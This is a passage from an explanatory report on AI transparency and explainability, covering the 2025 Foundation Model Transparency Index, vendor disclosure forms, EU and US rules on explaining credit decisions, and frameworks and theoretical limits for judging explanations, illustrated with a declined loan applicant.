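Much of the 17-point drop from the 2024 average of 58 comes from changes to the Index. Wan and colleagues kept 9 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, deliberately making several harder to meet. In 2024, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A few changes made indicators easier to meet, such as asking for the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

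DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney also joined the list of companies in 2025, and their scores of between 14 and 32 lowered the average. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell from about 55 to about 49. Seven of the nine scored lower, with Mistral losing 37 points and Meta 29, but IBM gained 31 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16.

Companies also participated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own website, the share of contacted companies that submitted a report about themselves fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The researchers wrote reports for six others from public information, and those reports scored about half as high as the companies' own. Part of the gap arises because a company writing its own report can disclose information that outsiders could not have found. Mistral and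 Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain some of the decline in their scores. Ten more companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part or did not reply, and have no score.

Companies that stopped answering questions they had answered before are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025, neither company disclosed the same kind of information, though the answers for the two years concern different models.

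### Company priorities and industry pressure

Wan and colleagues attribute the differences between companies mainly to how much each values transparency, and less to industry-wide pressures. Copyright lawsuits give every developer a reason to hide its training data, and competition gives it a reason to hide how much computing power it used. Yet IBM met all 34 indicators about the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Industry conditions evidently leave companies free to disclose nearly everything or nothing.

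This argument shows that disclosure is possible, but it may harm some companies more than others. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses, including IBM, scored 68 on average, while those that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Business customers may want assurances about training data before they build a product on a model, so IBM has a commercial reason to be open. IBM also estimated the total cost of one of its models at $10 million, which is small for this industry. Companies disclosed least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most. A developer whose lead depends on a much more expensive model may have more to lose, so the scores probably reflect different incentives as well as different priorities.

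Companies that mostly use AI rather than develop it, such as lenders, also say little about it in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any mention of 24 AI risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. They found no mention of any of these risks for 32% of the 100 largest companies, and estimate that the same is true of 62% of the largest 1,000 (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). A bank may well manage a risk without mentioning it publicly, but an applicant or investor has no way to tell.

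### What vendors tell public agencies

Buyers can also ask vendors for information directly. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 US public-sector organisations, has a standard form for this called the AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions cover what a system does, its training data, its performance and how the vendor manages risks. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

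The researchers graded the answers as minimal, partial or substantive. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 giving substantive answers. On training data, 22 gave minimal answers, such as that a model had learned from "tens of thousands of images". On performance, 21 reported no results, although 18 of them named a measure, such as accuracy. Others gave a number but did not describe the test. None reported a test on a public dataset, so an agency could not compare products.

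Some vendors answered the performance question by describing business benefits. One reported that its product cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70% to 90%. That is useful to a buyer, but a system can save time and still make serious mistakes.

The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, and many vendors saw theirs as a chance to advertise. They also worried about legal risk and about revealing methods that gave them a competitive edge. Public records laws added to these worries and can lead vendors to tell the government less, because competitors can request documents that vendors have given to government agencies.

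Other vendors could not answer because they had built their products on models such as GPT-4 and had no access to information about those models' training data. The developers' secrecy, which the Transparency Index measures, therefore also affects everyone who buys from these vendors.

Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that FactSheets are a poor basis for judging a product but a good way to start a conversation with the vendor. An agency can follow up a vague answer with questions, a trial or an independent audit. One agency employee recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it trusted that the agency was not trying to catch it out. The sample probably makes the market look better than it is, since it includes only vendors that agreed to fill in the form.

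### The case for secrecy

Organisations sometimes have good reasons to keep information secret. A scoring vendor, for example, may spend years working out which payment patterns predict default. If it had to publish its formula, competitors could copy it for free, and the vendor would have less reason to improve it.

Disclosure can also create security risks. Google told Wan and colleagues that details of its training data could help attackers poison it by planting harmful examples. It also argued that someone could combine figures on computing power with other details to reverse-engineer its models. The strength of these arguments depends on how much detail a company would have to give. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google, described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the Index's point. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can do this with little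 or no loss of security.

Applicants might also game a published model. In the lender's points table, someone whose debt-to-income ratio falls from 36% to 35% gains 50 points. An applicant who knew this could have a relative pay off a small loan, apply, and then borrow the money again. Their score would rise but their risk would not change. But an applicant who paid off the loan for good would be a safer borrower. Gaming is therefore a better reason to hide features that people can easily fake than to hide the importance of debt. This reason is strongest for fraud checks, where the people most interested in the rules may be trying to get round them.

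Compiling the information also takes time. The Index gave companies four weeks to complete their reports, with up to two more on request, and one company declined because its team was too busy. A small vendor could reasonably object to answering different questions from every customer, although a standard form reduces the work.

Companies also keep a good deal secret for more self-interested reasons, which don't justify the secrecy. A developer facing a copyright lawsuit has a reason not to list its data sources, and a company that reports a risk may make it easier for an injured customer to sue.

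Most of the better arguments against disclosure are about publication, and they are weaker against showing information to an auditor or a court in confidence. The EU's highest court adopted this kind of solution in a case about credit scoring.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), describes a case in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information, and a second court asked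 the CJEU what the company had to do in practice.

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used and how. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result, could be appropriate. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

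If the declined loan applicant lived in the EU, an adequate answer might list weekly income of £700, monthly debts of £1,274 and one missed payment. It could add that monthly debts of £1,061 would have raised the score to 600. An itemised list of the debts would be better still, because it would show the loan the applicant had already repaid.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its calculation logic and exact data sources were trade secrets, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ Judgement on Credit Scoring*. Austrian law generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would endanger a company's trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that wants to protect a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see.

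This prevents a company from being the only judge of its own claim to secrecy, while allowing it to keep a formula from competitors. It also gives authorities more work. Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access* predicts further questions about when and how companies should consult them. An authority would also need staff who can tell whether a disclosure would let a competitor rebuild the model.

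### When a decision counts as automated

The GDPR's specific duty to explain the logic applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The lender might also argue that its vendor only supplied a score, but the CJEU largely ruled out that argument in 2023. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

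The vendor in the loan example gave the applicant 30 points. Even with the maximum 80 points for income, the applicant's total would have been 480 + 80 + 30 = 590, below the cut-off. The vendor's score therefore ruled out approval unless a loan officer intervened, and the vendor might itself owe the applicant an explanation.

If a lender's officer genuinely reviews a case, the decision could fall outside the GDPR's special rules on automated decisions, but just clicking "confirm" probably isn't enough. A lender that keeps no record of the review may struggle to show which rules apply.

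The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive makes the law clearer for loans. It gives applicants a right to a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing, and to a review of the decision, even if the decision was not fully automated. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that develop and use AI, and these duties take effect at different times. North American laws also vary in what they require and when.

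| Rule | Who receives what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers of high-risk systems get instructions and help with interpreting outputs | Starts on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by a decision get an explanation of it | Not postponed, but with doubtful effect until December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Users learn that they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content | Started on 2 August 2026 |
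| AI Act, Article 53 | Regulators, business customers and the public get information about general-purpose models | Started on 2 August 2025 for new models |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Declined applicants get the main reasons | In force |
| California's laws on training data and frontier models | The public gets summaries of data and safety practices | Started on 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public and the state get information on frontier model safety | Due to start in 2027 |
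| Canada's Guideline E-23 | The bank supervisor can check how banks manage their models | Starts on 1 May 2027 |

Article 13 would help the lender more than the applicant. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that deployers can interpret their output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where relevant, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The Act treats most AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those used to detect financial fraud. The Act probably wouldn't cover the lender's points table if people had written all the table's rules, since the Act's definition of AI is meant to exclude such systems.

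The Article was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed it because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. Until it applies, a lender that wants this information from its vendor has to negotiate for it.

The amended Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that introduces a scoring system in November 2027 and keeps the same design could therefore avoid the Act's duties after the deadline. However, lenders regularly retrain their models on new loans, and they may disagree with regulators about when retraining counts as a significant change.

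### The uncertain start of the right in Article 86

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* is closer to what the applicant needs, because it lets a person ask the deployer of a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies when the deployer used the system's output to make the decision, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

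The right extends to decisions that people make with an AI system's help, so the lender could not avoid it just by involving a loan officer. The lender would also have to explain more than the score. If a separate rule on recent bankruptcies led to the refusal, that rule would surely be one of the decision's main elements. But the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and applicants for consumer credit now have a similar right under the Consumer Credit Directive.

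It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone it, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems adds to the doubt. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the rules on high-risk systems as postponed, without addressing this right separately. An applicant who wanted an explanation in December 2026 could rely more safely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

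Some of the Act's other transparency duties did start on time. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that chatbots and similar systems must now make clear that people are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A loan applicant would learn that the lender's chatbot is a machine, but not why the lender turned them down.

### Rules for general-purpose models

If the lender uses a large language model, the Act's rules on general-purpose models also place duties on the model's developer. The developer must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that these duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but that the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until August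 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

Only a small part of this information is for the public. Wan and colleagues wrote the Index's new data indicators to match the official template, so they expect the training-data summaries to raise scores in future editions. In the 2025 edition, companies that had signed at least part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models scored 11.2 points higher on average than the rest. This difference is not good evidence that the code works, because the code came out while the scoring was under way, and companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

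California also requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works. Another California law requires large developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, covers similar risks.

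A declined applicant could not use any of these state laws to find out why a particular lender said no. A conventional credit-scoring model is neither generative nor a frontier model. A summary of a language model's training data could at most help a lender decide whether to use that model.

Under Guideline E-23, Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, will expect federally regulated banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate the risk of each one and document how they develop, test and monitor it. The guideline covers AI models and models bought from other companies. It gives applicants no right to see these records, but a bank that follows it should have much more information to use when someone asks for an explanation.

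### Explanations that satisfy the law but tell people little

US lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days to notify an applicant of its decision, and if it refuses credit, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let a lender say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

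Even so, a lender can comply while disclosing little. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets the lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. A notice that listed only "debt-to-income ratio" and "payment history" could be enough. The applicant would not learn, for example, that the lender's threshold for the ratio is 35%, that exceeding it lowers their score by 50 points, or that the calculation included a loan they had already repaid.

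The lender also has some choice over which reasons come first. Under the commentary, it can compare the applicant with those who only just passed or with all applicants. Either way, it looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the group's average. Suppose the averages are as follows.

| Factor | Declined applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
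|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 30 | 35 | 55 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 50 points behind on debts and 5 behind on missed payments, so the notice would list debts first. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 20 points on debts and 25 on missed payments, so it would list missed payments first. Both notices would be accurate and lawful, but someone trying to improve their chances would draw different priorities from them. Under the commentary, a notice should give the main reasons for the refusal, and addressing those is not necessarily the quickest route to approval. On this points table, a clean payment record would still leave the applicant 20 points short.

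Two papers from 2026 suggest that short notices are only part of the problem. Freiesleben, Meding and König's proofs imply that even the counterfactual explanation the CJEU suggested would usually not show that a refusal was wrong. Górski's objection to technical explanations also applies, because a list of feature weights describes the lender's model without justifying its decision.

Defenders of the existing rules can reply that a notice helps applicants find and correct errors in their data. If a US lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and to tell the applicant about their rights to a free copy and to dispute mistakes. The applicant could then find the £300 loan in the file and have it removed, without any explanation of the model. This process doesn't help an applicant whose data are correct but whose risk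 the model has overestimated.

EU law addresses part of the criticism because the CJEU requires an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision. A notice too vague for that would not be legally sufficient. This is more demanding than a list of up to four factors, though the Court left national courts and authorities to decide what the standard requires in each case. A more technical explanation will not necessarily meet it, since even the legal experts in State and colleagues' small study struggled with such explanations.

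Neither system gives applicants an easy way to check that the stated reasons are the real ones. Regulation B requires the reasons to relate to factors the lender actually scored. For a complex model, though, the lender may have to identify the reasons with a post hoc method, and different methods can give different answers. A regulator with access to the model could rerun the application with lower debts or a clean payment record and compare the results with the notice. An applicant has only the notice and would first have to persuade the regulator to do this.

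## Frameworks for judging whether a system can be explained

An explanation can meet a lender's legal duties and still leave people unsure whether it is good enough. Several regulators and research groups have published frameworks for judging this. The frameworks use different criteria, so a lender could satisfy one and fall short of another.

### Six types of explanation from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute

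*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2022), guidance from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, the country's national institute for data science and AI, lists six types of explanation that an affected person might need. The declined applicant might receive the following.

| Type | What the applicant would learn |
|---|---|
| Rationale | A debt-to-income ratio of 42% earned no points, and the total was 50 points too low |
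| Responsibility | Who built and runs the scoring system, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | The figure of £1,274 a month for debts came from a data broker |
| Fairness | How the lender checks for discrimination, and whether it treated similar applicants alike |
| Safety and performance | How often the model is wrong about who will repay |
| Impact | How the lender considered and monitors the effects of its refusals on people |

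An organisation starts by describing its sector, what it uses the system for and how the decisions affect people. It then works through six tasks, which the ICO's *Summary of the tasks to undertake* sets out:

1. Choose which types of explanation to prioritise.
2. Collect and prepare the data with explanation in mind.
3. Build or buy a system from which staff can extract the explanations.
4. Translate the model's results into plain reasons.
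5. Train the staff who will use the model.
6. Decide how to present the explanation.

The result is a documented set of choices and a layered explanation that gives the priority types first and the others on request. According to the ICO's *Task 1*, rationale and responsibility should usually be priorities. A lender would probably add fairness, as the ICO does in its example of a hiring tool, because lending and hiring systems both use data about people's lives and backgrounds.

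The ICO's *Task 3* covers the choice of model. The regulator writes that the standards for justifying credit decisions largely require a fully transparent and easily understandable system. If a lender uses unconventional data, such as a phone's location, it should record what those data are supposed to reveal about the applicant. A lender should use a black-box model only if it has considered the risks beforehand, has the resources to manage them and can explain the results well enough with supplementary tools.

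The same page sorts common techniques into 11 that are broadly interpretable and four that are broadly black boxes. Decision trees are in the interpretable group, although the regulator notes that their readability depends on the number of inputs. A tree with 1,024 endpoints would be hard for an auditor to check, so the lender has to examine its actual model as well as look up the technique on the list.

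The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* points out that the information for most of the six types of explanation comes from an organisation's decisions and documents. A lender with a simple model but poor records would therefore struggle to follow the guidance.

Some evidence suggests that organisations find the guidance useful. Hackston (2021), in *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*, reports that the regulator, the ICO, consulted 56 organisations that use AI and personal data to make decisions about customers. They were positive overall but found the guidance long, and some thought parts of it unhelpful for small firms. Hackston worked for the ICO, and the consultation did not test whether customers received better explanations.

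The guidance describes good practice and is not a statutory code. The ICO is reviewing it after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed UK data protection law. In March 2026 the ICO consulted on separate draft guidance about automated decisions (ICO, 2026), and it also plans an AI code of practice.

### NIST's four principles

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe what an explainable system should do:

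- **Explanation:** it supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

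To apply the principles, an assessor needs the system, its explanations and a description of the audience. The assessor then judges each principle separately, since there is no overall score.

The lender's points table does well on the first three. It gives a reason for the refusal, most applicants could follow it, and it is exactly what produced the score. But the refusal is a mistake, because the debts include a £300-a-month loan that the applicant has already repaid. Phillips and colleagues separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, so an accurate explanation of a wrong decision still counts as accurate.

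The table does worse on knowledge limits. Someone who moved to the country last month has no missed payments on record and gets the full 60 points, the same as someone who has paid every bill for two years. To meet the principle, the lender would need a rule that identifies such applications and sends them to a loan officer instead of scoring them.

Accuracy and meaningfulness can also conflict. A complete description of 500 decision trees would be accurate but useless to an applicant, who could understand a one-line reason even though it left a lot out. Phillips and colleagues accept simple explanations for some audiences, and warn that there may be no measure of explanation accuracy that suits every case. An assessor therefore has to decide how much a lender's explanation may leave out.

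The principles do not cover how an organisation uses a system, so the auditor can't use them to find out whether a loan officer ever opened the applicant's file. They also don't require that the applicant be able to act on the explanation, a requirement that Murray-Rust and colleagues include in their definition of meaningful transparency for public services.

NIST held a public workshop and invited comments on the principles, which Phillips and colleagues expected to refine further. They present the principles as a basis for developing measurements, so a lender cannot treat them as a finished test.

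### Weighing the costs and benefits of an explanation

Explanations take work to produce, so more explanation is not always better. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for finding the right amount.

The assessor first establishes who the explanation is for, how the organisation uses the system, how much harm it could do and what the law requires. The assessor then examines the available tools, such as post hoc methods and hybrid models that combine machine learning with explicit rules. Finally, the assessor chooses which global and local explanations to provide, taking into account their costs, including those of creating and storing logs of decisions.

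Beaudouin and colleagues consider an explanation socially useful only if its total benefits to society exceed its costs. Suppose the lender is thinking of sending every declined applicant an itemised list of debts. If each list costs c, and a share p of the lists reveals a mistake that changes the decision, the lists are worth sending when

p × b > c

where b is the average benefit of correcting such a mistake. At £2 a list, with one useful correction per 100 lists, b has to be more than £200. Getting a loan that was wrongly refused could easily be worth that much to an applicant, so the lists look worthwhile. Publishing the source code would probably cost more and help fewer applicants, although Beaudouin and colleagues think a court might need it after a serious accident.

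This comparison is useful because it makes the lender consider specific explanations instead of promising to be "transparent". But b is hard to measure, especially if it includes benefits such as dignity or trust. The lender also pays the £2 while the applicant receives most of the benefit, so a lender that counted only its own gains would explain too little. Beaudouin and colleagues propose an impact assessment reviewed by an independent body, which could correct for this. Their paper sets out a method but does not report results from using it.

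### Accepting less explanation for better performance

Bank supervisors have a similar problem with models that perform well but are hard to explain. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, reviews model risk management guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple explicitly mention explainability, but many of their other requirements depend on it. For example, an independent reviewer can't easily judge whether a model is conceptually sound without understanding how it works.

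Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that deep neural networks and large language models may fail these requirements if supervisors apply them strictly. They suggest a more flexible approach, which a supervisor could apply roughly as follows:

1. Set a higher standard of explanation for riskier uses, such as decisions that a bank must explain to customers.
2. Have the bank justify a complex model by comparing its performance with a simpler one's under varied conditions.
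3. If the complex model falls short of the standard, allow it only if the shortfall is limited and the model performs unambiguously and significantly better.
4. Require safeguards to make up for the shortfall.

The safeguards might include frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, closer monitoring, human oversight and "circuit breakers" that automatically stop the model in extreme situations. The bank should also be ready to withdraw the model quickly. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could allow complex models only for certain types of risk, or set a stricter minimum on the capital figures those models produce.

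The case for this approach is that a ban could deprive customers and banks of better predictions. If a complex model prevents defaults without turning away good borrowers, refusing to use it would lead to avoidable defaults. But Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite the view of Canada's bank supervisor and the Global Risk Institute that complex models are not always more accurate.

The safeguards also do little to help an individual applicant. A circuit breaker can limit the damage from a faulty model, but it does not explain why an applicant was refused. Human oversight may be weaker than it sounds, since people in several experiments often followed wrong AI advice. And an exception from a bank supervisor would not remove an applicant's separate legal right to be given reasons.

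The paper is a proposal by its four authors and not official policy. It includes no trial of the exceptions it recommends.

### International standards and a list of measures

In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published two documents on explainability and transparency. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes methods for explaining AI systems and relates them to the aims of different groups of people over a system's life. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information people may need about an AI system, giving suppliers and customers a shared vocabulary.

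The lender could use that vocabulary in its contract with its scoring vendor. But ISO's public summaries give no threshold for when a system is explainable enough, so neither document appears in the comparisons below. Both are also too recent for there to be much evidence about their use.

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, offer a more practical list. In their training framework, trainees start with a description of an AI project and use a checklist to identify its ethical problems. They then choose a limited number of measures, typically up to eight, from a portfolio of 119. Each measure is labelled technical, organisational or both.

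Of the 11 measures under transparency, seven are organisational, two are technical and two are both. The organisational ones include telling people how a system may affect them and giving them enough information to contest a decision. This supports the view that an organisation cannot achieve transparency just by installing an explanation tool.

The labels can also be misleading. Tracing data to their source counts as a technical measure, but the lender can't trace the £300 debt, however good its software is, if the broker never passes on where the debt came from. That measure is listed under robustness and safety, so a lender that read only the transparency section would miss it. The 119 measures don't include preferring a model that people can read.

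Prégent and Grinbaum tried the framework in 11 training sessions with a total of 432 participants, 250 of them engineering students in one session. They used the sessions to improve the materials but did not measure what people learned or whether anyone later built a more transparent system.

### Three verdicts on the lender's model

Suppose the lender is considering replacing its points table with an ensemble of 500 boosted trees. For the same number of loans, the share of borrowers who default would fall from 5% to 4%. The lender would explain refusals with SHAP. It would also start recording the source of every debt and the loan officer's reasons in each file.

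| Framework | Points table, poor records | 500 trees, good records |
|---|---|---|
| ICO and The Alan Turing Institute | Falls short: the file lacks the sources of the debts and any officer's reasons | Doubtful: credit decisions call for an interpretable model |
| Phillips and colleagues (NIST) | Mostly passes: the reasons are clear and accurate, but the table scores people with no credit record | Undecided until someone tests whether SHAP describes the model accurately |
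| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Probably passes, if the lender understands the vendor's part of the score | Could pass with safeguards, if the improvement is clear and significant |

The records matter a great deal under the UK guidance because the guidance covers the whole decision, including the data and the staff. NIST's principles concern the system and its explanations, so the officer's missing reasons do not count against the points table.

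The fall in defaults, 100 fewer on 10,000 loans, affects the verdicts in a similar way. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let the lender weigh it against a weaker explanation. Under NIST's principles, better predictions do not make an explanation more accurate. The UK regulator lets organisations consider performance, but its advice on credit starts with a strong preference for models that people can understand.

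The lender may be able to avoid the disagreement by using an additive model. If that model also had a default rate of 4%, and the lender kept good records, the trees would have no advantage to justify their complexity. The UK regulator and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues both recommend considering simpler models, so the lender should compare the two before arguing for an exception.

### What each framework covers

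The table shows which determinants of explainability each framework includes. "No" means that a determinant is not among the framework's main criteria or steps, even if its authors mention it elsewhere. The last row is the answerability framework that Brännström and colleagues applied to a recruitment tool.

| Framework | Model | Explanation method | Data | Supply chain | Procedures | Incentives and law |
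|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO and The Alan Turing Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Phillips and colleagues (NIST) | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Beaudouin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Prégent and Grinbaum | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Answerability | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

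These ratings involve some judgement, but the weakness on supply chains is clear. If a purchased model can't be explained on its own, the ICO suggests adding another model. The extra model cannot show that the broker's record is out of date.

Supervisors also differ in how they treat models bought from vendors. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that US and Japanese guidelines let banks adapt their checks when a vendor withholds information, whereas the UAE's central bank considers a model unfit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. The same vendor model could therefore be acceptable in one country and not in another. In their checklist for reviewers, Prégent and Grinbaum ask whether a project uses another company's system, but none of their measures is about getting information from a supplier.

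All the frameworks take into account that different people need different explanations. The UK guidance separates staff, affected people and auditors, and Beaudouin and colleagues treat the audience as part of the context. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend using several explanation methods to meet different needs, and note that most existing requirements for banks do not distinguish between audiences. Only the answerability framework systematically compares the questions people in each role have with the records they can see.

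### Whether two assessors would agree

Two people who apply the same framework to the same lender could easily reach different results. The ICO says choosing which explanations to prioritise is "not an exact science", and asks organisations to document their reasons. Assessors using NIST's principles will probably agree on whether the lender gave an explanation, but they may disagree about whether applicants understand it. Beaudouin and colleagues' method requires assessors to estimate benefits, so one who values a corrected refusal at £150 would reject the itemised lists, while one who values it at £500 would approve them.

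Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold for an acceptable explanation depends on the context and the assessor's requirements. They also give no figure for a "significant" improvement in performance. One supervisor might consider a fall in defaults from 5% to 4% significant, while another might require a fall to 3%.

In Prégent and Grinbaum's training sessions, people with a legal background tended to focus on privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness. Only some groups reached a consensus after discussion. The facilitators treated disagreement as normal and useful for learning, which is reasonable in a classroom but less satisfactory when a regulator has to approve a model.

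The answerability framework has the most exact rule, but as with the recruitment tool, its results depend on how the assessors set it up.

There seems to be no published test in which separate teams applied any of these frameworks to the same system and compared their results. Such a test would be fairly cheap. Two auditors could independently answer 50 yes-or-no questions about the lender, such as whether its records show the source of each debt. A standard measure of their agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for matches that would happen by chance:

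κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each auditor answers "yes" to 35 of the 50 questions and they agree on 40. The observed agreement is 0.80 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so κ is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The auditors could then review the ten questions on which they disagreed and decide whether to reword the framework or ask the lender for better records.

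## Why explainability cannot be guaranteed in general

An auditor can judge whether one lender's system is explainable enough, but a regulator might want a guarantee that covers every system of a certain kind, including those nobody has built yet.

A guarantee of explainability would have to specify the kind of explanation, the inputs it covers and how faithful it will be, and the recipient would have to be able to use the explanation. "Our decisions are explainable" specifies none of this. A lender could instead promise three things: for every refusal, it will name a change that would have led to approval; rerunning the model will confirm this; and the applicant will understand the letter. If the lender scores applications with a points table, it can keep at least the first two promises. For AI systems in general, several mathematical results rule out more ambitious promises, though they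 often rule out less than the papers presenting them suggest.

### How long a complete explanation has to be

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) conclude from a proof that an AI system can't combine a complex task, good performance, and an explanation that is both readable and completely faithful. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed computer program can use it to calculate, to any desired precision, the probability that the system gives to each possible output.

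The proof uses two measures. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A text that repeats "01" a million times has low complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can produce them. The conditional version, C(y | x), is the length of the shortest program that produces y from an input x, such as a loan application.

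Log loss measures how badly a model predicts. If the model gives the correct output a probability Q, its log loss is −log₂ Q bits. The loss is 1 bit when Q is one half, 10 bits when Q is 1 in 1,024, and zero when Q is 1.

For an input x, a correct output y and a completely faithful explanation that is ℓ bits long, the theorem states that

−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI system, the input or the output. Apart from the small terms, the log loss and the length of the explanation must add up to at least the complexity of the output. The same holds for averages over many inputs.

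The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. Anyone with the explanation can calculate the probability of every output, so a standard coding method can specify the correct one in about as many bits as the log loss. The explanation and this code form a program that produces y from x, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program.

Suppose a lender's language model writes reports on applicants, and the shortest program that produces the ideal report on one applicant is 10,000 bits long. If the model's log loss on that report is 2,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs about 8,000 bits. A worse model, with a loss of 6,000 bits, could have a completely faithful explanation of about 4,000 bits.

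At seven bits per character, 8,000 bits is about 1,140 characters, which takes roughly a minute to read. The limit therefore makes explanations unreadable only when the numbers are much larger. Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's code and weights are themselves a completely faithful explanation. For a model with 7 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, the weights alone come to 28 billion bits. Someone reading day and night, at about 4 billion bits a year, would need seven years to finish. But a shorter explanation might exist.

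### When the limit matters

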